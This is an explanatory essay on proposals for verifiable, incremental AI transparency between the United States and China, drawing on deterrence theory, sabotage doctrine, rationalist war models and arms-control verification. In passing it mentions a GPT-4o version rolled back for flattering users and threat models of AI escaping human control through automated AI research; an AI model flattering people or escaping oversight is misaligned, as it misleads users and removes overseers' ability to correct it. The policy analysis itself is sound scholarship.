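# Verifiable transparency in small steps as a way to lower the risk of AI escalation between great powers

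## The proposal and the terms it uses

Verifiable transparency in small steps is a proposal for managing the rivalry between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. Each government, or the companies under its jurisdiction, would disclose limited facts about its AI in a form the other side can check. This is meant to reduce the risk that one government badly misjudges what the other has built, or is about to build, and acts on the mistake.

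The political scientist Sarah Kreps proposed the idea in September 2025 in a four-page chapter called "Racing Toward Clarity". It appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection that the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned. She wrote that transparency could be incremental, "a series of verifiable steps" that make the worst kinds of escalation less probable. The phrase is only part of one sentence, and most of the chapter defends a different claim, that the world would be safer if very advanced AI came sooner. A reader can accept the small steps without agreeing that AI should come sooner, and people who disagree with her about speed have arrived at similar steps by different reasoning.

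### The security dilemma

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the usual definition, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Putting bars on a house's windows doesn't endanger other households, but building a navy can endanger other states. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that its only use could be against them. They often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

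Jervis compared the predicament to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts the others has a reason to go for the rabbit first. In his account, cooperation becomes more likely when each side has reason to expect it from the other, or when being let down does less harm. A small disclosure could help a little in both ways, because it gives the rival some evidence that the discloser will cooperate, and the discloser loses little if the rival offers nothing back.

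### How developers build a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which draw a great deal of electricity. *Compute* is the computing power these chips supply, measured either in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). The developer gathers data, including much of the text on the internet, and begins a *training run*, the long computation in which the chips adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts that data well. In a further stage, the model attempts problems by trial and error, and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Improvement comes increasingly from refinements after the main run, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's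 international scientific assessment.

The developer then tests the model and deploys it, which means letting customers or government agencies use it. A developer may keep a finished model to itself for a while before deploying it, so the best model on sale is not always the best one that exists.

Testers rely heavily on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. PostTrainBench, for instance, measures how well an AI system can improve an existing model within ten hours on a single chip. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, gives a score of 9.9% for a model from September 2025, 23.2% for the leader in March 2026 and 44.7% for a new system in August, against a human baseline of 51.1%. The August result came from a start-up's software wrapped around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without it. A government reading these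 scores would learn something about how fast AI is coming to do AI research, but if it saw only a model's score without such software, it could underestimate what the model can do by about ten points.

An *audit* goes further than a published score because someone outside the developer examines records, facilities or the model itself to check a claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* singles out compute as a promising target for verification because large clusters of chips are physical and measurable, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The finished model is much harder to check because even its own developers struggle to establish many of its properties.

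### From uncertainty to small disclosures

Kreps defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She sees the danger in the years before such a system exists, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Governments in that period do not know how close a rival is, what it intends or what would provoke it, and she argues that this uncertainty leads them to miscalculate more than the power of the technology does. She compares the period to the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

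AI makes the problem worse because governments have nothing like missiles to count. Progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and the companies that lead the work have their own timetables and incentives. A government therefore has to guess, and if it cannot tell a defensive programme from an offensive one, it tends to assume the worst. In the extreme case, it may strike before its adversary grows stronger.

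Kreps proposes moderate transparency. Key governments and competing companies would see published evaluations, compute footprints (roughly, how much computing power a developer uses) and disclosures about models. Developers could keep designs and training data secret, and nobody would have to admit inspectors. Rivals could use these indicators to correct their expectations over time. She expects resistance because a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage, and she names China as a government that might see an advantage in secrecy. But even a secretive state has reason to avoid a catastrophic misjudgment, so partial disclosure may be possible where full openness is not.

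The chapter depends on some large assumptions. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, roughly between 2040 and 2055, with partial precursors sooner. She also assumes moderate transparency for the sake of argument and does not show how rivals would achieve it. She mentions compute tracking, hardware audits and the energy signature of data centres as ways to check development without intrusive inspection, but does not put them in order or discuss how much each would reveal. She welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. This helps governments examine released models, but they learn nothing more about the models developers keep in-house.

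Her reading of the security dilemma is also narrower than Jervis's. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, feared the German fleet because naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while a British naval victory would bring Britain no closer to taking Berlin. An accurate count of German ships would have reassured him only if he had been overestimating their number.

### What "verifiable" adds

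Most of the signals on Kreps's list are statements a developer would make about itself. The field uses separate terms for making such a statement and for whether a rival should believe it. Suppose a Chinese company is about to start a very large training run.

- *Transparency*: the company publishes the size of the run. American officials may or may not believe it.
- *Verification*: American officials read a tamper-proof power meter at the data centre, and so can check the figure without taking the company's word for it.
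- *Confidence-building measure*: the two governments agree to notify each other before every run of that size. Each may still train whatever it likes.
- *Arms control*: the two governments agree that neither will train anything larger.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same distinction between the last two: confidence-building measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, while arms control does so through agreed limits and reductions. Verification can serve either, since a government might want proof that its rival is keeping to a limit or only that a notification was true.

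Adversaries have managed verification before, in a field at least as secretive as AI. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage cites on-site inspections of nuclear weapons facilities and of chemical plants, where inspectors look for weapons production while protecting the owners' trade secrets. The precedent he finds most inspiring is the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment, in which the two countries tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He would like to see similar trials of verification methods for AI, starting with companies' systems and leaving military ones for later.

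Verification tools are less mature for AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years to develop and install widely. It suggests starting with self-reporting and with logs that cryptography makes hard to falsify. The first steps would therefore be closer to plain transparency than the word "verifiable" implies.

### Whether speed makes rivals safer

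Kreps argues for reaching AGI quickly because she thinks the danger lies in the murky period before it arrives, and a shorter period gives governments fewer chances to make a serious mistake. She also expects AGI to be useful as "cognitive infrastructure" that could forecast how an adversary would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect an economy. Rivals who shared such forecasts, in her view, would misread each other less. She grants that the systems could make errors and that governments might trust them too much.

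In the next chapter of the same volume, Brundage treats speed as the hazard. AI is hard to build safely and developers benefit from being first, so they cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held a model back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were describing outside tests that lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage concedes that better procedures could explain some of this change. But if they did, he argues, fewer known faults should have reached the public, and OpenAI had just had to roll back a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. He expects competition between states to have the same effect with higher stakes. The crises he has in mind include a war that automated systems escalate before people can step in, an attack by a state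 that fears its rival is near a decisive capability, a terrorist's AI-assisted biological weapon, and the loss of human control over a frontier system.

His remarks about time pose the greatest difficulty for Kreps. The Cold War superpowers reached a somewhat stable balance only after they had spent a long time working out concepts, talking to each other's militaries and developing confidence-building measures. With AI, the strategic position could change within weeks or months. Acceleration would shorten the period of uncertainty, but also the time available to arrange disclosures that might reduce that uncertainty.

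Neither chapter tests its claim. Brundage's commercial examples show that competing developers hurry, but it takes a further inference to conclude that states that hurry end up in a crisis. I still think Kreps has the weaker position on speed, because by her own account acceleration is safe only if rivals can watch each other's progress.

Her case for speed depends on transparency, but one can argue for transparency without favoring speed. If knowing roughly how much compute its rival has makes a government less likely to blunder, that is true whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The interim may also be short, because many people now expect AGI within a decade, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. That would leave much less time for acceleration to shorten.

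### Small steps without the hurry

Brundage had already argued for gradual disclosure before the two chapters appeared, and he did not argue for going faster. He proposed that rivals share information tit for tat to build trust over time. A developer who knew that others were taking precautions would be freer to take them too. His chapter in the 2025 volume adds joint safety research, reciprocal visits to laboratories and advance notice of major model releases.

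*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) seeks to stop the race by banning AI training above a set threshold. But it too starts with disclosure and communication, so that neither side mistakes rapid progress for a sign of imminent aggression, and binding limits come afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take no position on how fast AI should develop. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI development follows.

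In theory, transparency might matter especially to those who want to go slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance. A safety threshold X rises at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. The risk depends on the gap D = A − X, where A is the leading firm's capability. There is no risk while D is zero or negative. Once D is positive, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, they can sustain restraint, with both keeping level with the safety threshold.

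Fudenberg and Koh then added a delay before each firm could see the other's internal progress. A longer delay let a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responded, and made restraint harder to sustain. The players in the model are profit-seeking firms, though the two economists think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less encouraging. In it, stopping is permanent and neither firm is sure that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster news about the rival can make things worse before it makes them better. Each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so an arrangement in which both stop early can't be sustained.

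A disclosure can also lead a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability. The proof concerns only the danger, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival learns that it may be behind. If such findings are a strong enough sign of a lead worth chasing, the rival speeds up with some probability, even though it fully believes the warning. In the model, if a laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings still reduce that risk overall, even after accounting for the rival's response. How often warnings speed up rivals outside the model is unknown. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, and Ding notes that it cannot be determined from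 public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

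## How misjudging a rival's AI could lead to an attack

A government that learns of a rival's breakthrough may speed up its own work, as in Ding's model, or it may try to stop the rival by force. Kreps warns of such attacks but does not explain how a suspicion would lead leaders to decide on one. Anyone designing a disclosure needs to understand this process, because a disclosure can correct only some of the beliefs behind that decision.

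In a later chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that AI can cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and they then decide that force is a good idea despite the losses and risks. He concentrates on the decision because most discussion concerns the motive. He also assumes that wars do not start by accident, and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. If he is right, disclosures should aim to prevent a deliberate attack on a rival whose AI is much less advanced, or less threatening, than the attacker believes.

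### From suspicion to sabotage

A *preventive attack* is force or sabotage that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a *pre-emptive attack*, a state expects the enemy to strike and tries to strike first. Mueller considers prevention the path to war most relevant to the AI race. The temptation to attack would be greatest if one country seemed about to win the race and gain sole control of the technology. Enthusiasts have claimed that AGI could give its owner weapons nobody can defend against, protection even from a nuclear strike, extremely fast economic growth and the means to manipulate other countries' politics. A leader who believed this might see falling behind as a threat to the state's survival. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep its lead.

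An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or the models themselves, and could threaten or kill researchers and investors. The methods Mueller lists range from missile strikes and assassination to hacking and very subtle sabotage. Governments have used or considered nearly all of them against other countries' nuclear programmes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, but the Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities.

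Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospect of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side knows that attacking would lead to its own destruction. Suppose one country races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals have reason to disable the project either way, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage under MAIM comes before any attack and is based on what the saboteur believes about the project.

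They most want to deter what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running at once, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

They also describe a series of escalating responses. Intelligence agencies would begin by spying on a developer's messages and staff. They might then steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power station would come next, followed by physical strikes and finally by threats to things unconnected with AI. The early steps are probably the most tempting. Training runs turn out unpredictably anyway, so the victim may never realise that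 anyone interfered, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden needs less certainty before acting. The same unpredictability could lead a developer whose run failed for ordinary reasons to suspect sabotage and persuade its government to retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### Whether rivals can see the trigger

MAIM works only if each government can tell roughly how far the other has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that they can. Outsiders can most easily watch chips, data centres and computing power, but these may give little warning of a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than American developers used for frontier models, and senior American officials professed surprise when it was released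 in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence agencies can gather and interpret the evidence, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once. More spying would also increase the risk of theft, because spies who can measure a rival's technology can also steal it.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project and perhaps provoke retaliation. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead. A government that thinks missing a real breakthrough would be fatal will act on thinner evidence, which makes false alarms more dangerous. Each side can work this out about the other, and may attack first because it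 expects an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They would rather have rivals discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage than leave them to guess. They argue that the threshold for sabotage need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shown interest in testing how destructive it would have to be. They add that, on most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

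They are right that governments would be guessing with or without a doctrine, but the line they have chosen is very hard to see from outside. A satellite can show a data centre growing, but not whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside. Most of the indicators on Kreps's list would have the same limit, because a benchmark score or a compute total doesn't show who did the work.

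Hendrycks and colleagues accept that governments need better evidence than spies can supply. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. Under MAIM, states would therefore disclose information because a rival threatened them, whereas Kreps hopes each side will do so out of self-interest.

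### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

The political scientist James Fearon thinks governments have much less to fear from a rival's AGI than proponents of MAIM think. In his chapter of the 2025 volume, he points out that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI would remove that kind of protection only if it made possible either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon.

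A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. A government that feared such a strike could add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. Its generals could even choose among plans by tossing a coin, and a machine without the necessary information could not predict the result. Missile defence would be even harder, and a country whose missiles were blocked might smuggle its bombs in. Fearon concludes that fear of coming second does not justify a preventive attack.

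Fearon's argument does not cover AI systems that act on their own and threaten everyone, on which he says he has no considered view. A submarine fleet may deter a foreign government, but it would be little use against a system that no government controls, and fear of such a system is half of the motive for an attack in MAIM. Fearon also grants that a small improvement in first-strike ability could matter in an intense crisis, when each side worries that the other will attack first.

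Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, gives more practical reasons, some of them from an earlier essay he wrote with Mueller and Iskander Rehman. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would bring total dominance. He would rather the two countries rely on mutual restraint and resilience.

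The difficulty of destroying hundreds of targets is a good reason to doubt a bombing campaign, but a weaker reason to doubt covert sabotage, which might need only one insider at the right laboratory.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat at the moment. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans pioneer AI and then make better use of the results. In that case it would want to spy on American laboratories, and attacking them could be counterproductive.

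This could change if leaders came to believe otherwise, and Mueller thinks their beliefs matter more than how fast AGI is actually approaching or what it would do. He cites Japan in 1941, whose government launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race would feel something similar. Even if Fearon is entirely correct about submarines, leaders who don't accept his reasoning could still order an attack.

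Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Another RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether the race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI summed up its answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Briefing politicians on what AI may soon do could therefore increase tensions. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he notes that the American government has little influence on the matter compared with companies that want to attract investment.

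### When a disclosure prevents an attack and when it causes one

A simple rule combines these beliefs. Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival being near dominance, K the losses from attacking, and D the losses an attack would prevent if the rival really were near dominance. The government attacks when *p* × D is greater than K, or equivalently when *p* is greater than K/D. For example, with invented values of 20 for K and 100 for D, the government attacks once *p* rises above 0.2.

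Say *p* starts at 0.1. Then the government's spies report something alarming, such as a surge in chip purchases. They would see this with probability 0.8 if the rival were near dominance and 0.3 if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

*p* = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23.

That is above 0.2, so the government prepares to attack, even though the odds are still more than three to one against the rival being near dominance.

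The rival now discloses how it has been using its chips. The disclosure looks clean with probability 0.7 if the rival is not near dominance and 0.1 if it is. A clean result lowers *p* to 0.04, and the government calls off the attack. An unclean result raises *p* to 0.47, and the attack goes ahead. For a rival that is not near dominance, disclosing cuts the chance of an attack from certainty to 30%.

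Now suppose that the government was less worried to begin with, at *p* = 0.15, and had no plans to attack. A clean disclosure would not change its decision, but an unclean one would raise *p* to 0.35 and lead it to attack. Disclosure would therefore raise a harmless rival's chance of being attacked from zero to 30%.

| *p* before the disclosure | *p* if it looks clean | *p* if it does not | What the disclosure can do |
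|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 | Nothing, as no attack follows either way |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.35 | Cause an attack |
| 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.47 | Prevent an attack |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.88 | Nothing, as an attack follows either way |

With these numbers, a disclosure can prevent an attack if *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.64, and can provoke one if *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.2. Disclosure therefore helps most when suspicion is high but can still be calmed. When suspicion is low, an ambiguous disclosure can do harm. A designer can reduce the harm by choosing to disclose facts that will nearly always make a harmless project look clean. If harmless projects looked clean 95% of the time, the 30% risk in both cases would fall to 5%.

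The country that receives the information gains in both cases. At *p* = 0.15, its expected loss from doing nothing is 15. With the disclosure, it attacks 39% of the time, losing 20 each time, and suffers the damage of 100 in another 1.5% of cases, so its expected loss falls to 9.3. The disclosing country bears the extra risk, which is one reason for states to hesitate to disclose even when openness would reduce their rival's uncertainty.

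A rival that really is near dominance will also look safe one time in ten. The government then stands down even though the danger is real. This is a case of *false reassurance*, in which a disclosure is accurate or accepted but leaves a real danger unseen.

A report about chips changes only *p*, but the threshold can also change. If covert sabotage costs 5 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the government attacks at its original belief of 0.1 without any alarming news. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend therefore has a separate benefit, because attacking an AI industry that is harder to disrupt costs more for what it achieves. If Fearon persuaded the government that a rival's success would do only half as much damage, the threshold would rise to 0.4, and the alarming report would no longer provoke an attack.

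The example also assumes that leaders revise their beliefs correctly, and they may not. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find some word or action that fits what they already suspect. In his reading of history, bad decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information did a good deal to cause major wars.

### Wars that better information would not prevent

War costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, written thirty years before his chapter on AGI, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that reason well sometimes fail to reach one, and found two convincing answers.

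One cause of war is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that other governments don't, and they can gain by misleading those governments. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held Japan's army in contempt. The Japanese were willing to compromise if the Russians would too, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about how good their forces were, and explaining how they planned to win might have reduced Japan's chances of winning.

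A government could have reasons to overstate or understate its AI capabilities. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to the AI race, repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighters over its military parades more than once so that foreigners would overcount them. In AI Frontiers, Arnold expects a country nearing superintelligence to play down its progress to avoid sabotage. Verification could help against both kinds of deception.

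There is some historical reason to doubt that leaders would respond as the example assumes. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firm stand as a sign that its forces were stronger than they had thought, although they very often revised their views of its resolve. A power meter reading is better evidence than a tough negotiating position, so leaders might pay it more attention.

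Fearon's other answer is the *commitment problem*, a state's inability to bind itself not to use future strength, even when everyone knows the facts. In his model, a rising state and a declining one divide something of value in every period, and the rising state will soon be better placed to demand a larger share. The declining state attacks now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, and *c* is the damage a war would do to the declining state. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values next period's share compared with this period's.

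An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. The two states divide something worth 1 each year. The rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on. Each side would lose 0.5 from fighting, whoever wins. The discount factor δ is 0.9, so all the years together are worth 10 today.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 4.5, which is half of 10, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state can at most let it have everything this year. From next year, the declining state would have to accept 0.05 a year, for a total of 1.45, so it fights now. Both would have done better if the rising state had promised the declining state 0.47 a year and kept its promise. The declining state would have received 4.7 and the rising state 5.3, while each expects only 4.5 from war. But the rising state will be tempted to break that promise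 as soon as it is stronger, and nobody can enforce it.

Neither state is mistaken about anything. If the declining state had wrongly believed that the balance would stay at 50%, it would have had no reason to attack, and an accurate disclosure of its rival's coming strength would have started the war. Disclosure can help prevent wars that come from private information, but it does not solve a commitment problem and can reveal one to a government that had not noticed it.

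The commitment problem could be unusually severe with superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold that country to its earlier promises. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Suppose Russia feared that an American laboratory was six months from superintelligence, and a verified disclosure showed that it was two years away. The disclosure might well prevent a hasty attack, but Russia would still fear what would happen after those two years.

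Fearon saw one way to avoid an attack, which is for the rising state to limit its new strength or hand some of it over. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI would be to give up chips or share models. Only reporting on them would not be enough.

The two causes of war can also work together, as Fearon thinks they did in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use it to press harder in the Balkans. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped, at the start of the crisis, that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, but they may also have misjudged how large the risk was.

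## Choosing what to reveal without exposing too much

A government that wants to reassure a rival has to disclose information that the rival may be able to use in a war. For example, records proving that a data centre only serves customers might also show how quickly the country could switch its chips to military work. Under this *transparency-security trade-off*, evidence of compliance may also reveal secrets or targets, so a state may refuse a disclosure that would otherwise make both sides safer.

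### When no level of openness will do

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race, mainly because the inspections needed to verify compliance would reveal too much else. Fear of cheating is the more common explanation, but a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

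In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it, though they get similar results when both can arm. Any agreement has to meet a *transparency requirement*, which is that cheating must not pay. This holds when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and the watcher could offer all of it as a reward for restraint. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

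An agreement must also meet a *security requirement*, which limits how much a state can reveal. Past a certain point, the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement. The monitored state can foresee this, so it refuses access.

The two requirements can conflict, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10, a war now would leave each side with 4, and a state with the new weapon could demand 9. Each attempt to build it costs 0.1 and works 30% of the time, δ is 0.9, and the watcher sees nothing without the other side's help. If complete openness would shift 0.5 of the value of a war to the watcher, and partial openness a proportional share, an agreement works as long as the watcher catches at least 63% of unfinished attempts. If complete openness would shift 1, no level of inspection meets both requirements,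 because the watcher must catch at least 72% but the watched state is unsafe above 61%.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, some level of inspection would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. Making a check less revealing may therefore achieve more than making it more thorough.

Kreps's steps would not limit what anyone may build, so they require less transparency. A disclosure only has to be informative enough to change a worried rival's mind. But the security requirement is just as strict, and the reward for openness is smaller because both sides keep spending on the race.

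Coe and Vaynman's most troubling case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off between transparency and security. That is hard to know, since it assumes that weapons were the main American motive. But the case shows that a government may refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to what the inspectors are looking for. If China kept American experts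 out of a data centre, that would be weak evidence of a dangerous project inside.

### The dead zone

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They assessed each technology's distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when a technology is widely used, a close inspection reveals more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy.

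| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear fuel: treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites and biotechnology: almost no treaties |

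Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the *dead zone*. Anti-satellite weapons fall into it, and the superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict them. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said the shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. By then satellites also supported much of their conventional military power, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much. The only treaty Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

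They expect AI to fall there too, because any sign that a system has a military purpose is likely to lie deep in its code, and because armed forces and companies will use AI for almost everything. In a later chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but a close look at an AI model could expose military systems and trade secrets.

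This is a prediction and not one of the study's findings, because AI was not among the 24 technologies it covered. The study excluded any technology that only improves other weapons.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the argument for AI in general but not for a project to build superintelligence. With current methods, such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. The rest of the economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. A state could also keep the project's chips separate from those that run its military AI, so inspectors would learn little beyond the project itself. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would become harder if developers learned to train such a system on far fewer chips or to spread the work over many sites.

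Their exception is narrower than it looks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Companies also train frontier models to sell them, so the largest training runs are part of ordinary business. Governments could make companies separate this work, but they would have to pay for it and have it done before inspectors arrived.

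### An AI cartel

The history of missiles shows that government policy can move a technology further from the dead zone. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Americans wanted to inspect them all. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not. Nobody had made this change to help arms control, but afterwards the Americans stopped asking for inspections.

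Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI powers to do something similar on purpose. They propose an "AI cartel", a small group of states and companies that would make military AI systems easy to recognise. Members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in ways not required of civilian systems. Auditors would check compliance, and countries outside the group would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members set rules for nuclear exports and impose stricter ones on outsiders.

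Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also large customers for AI and could buy only from members.

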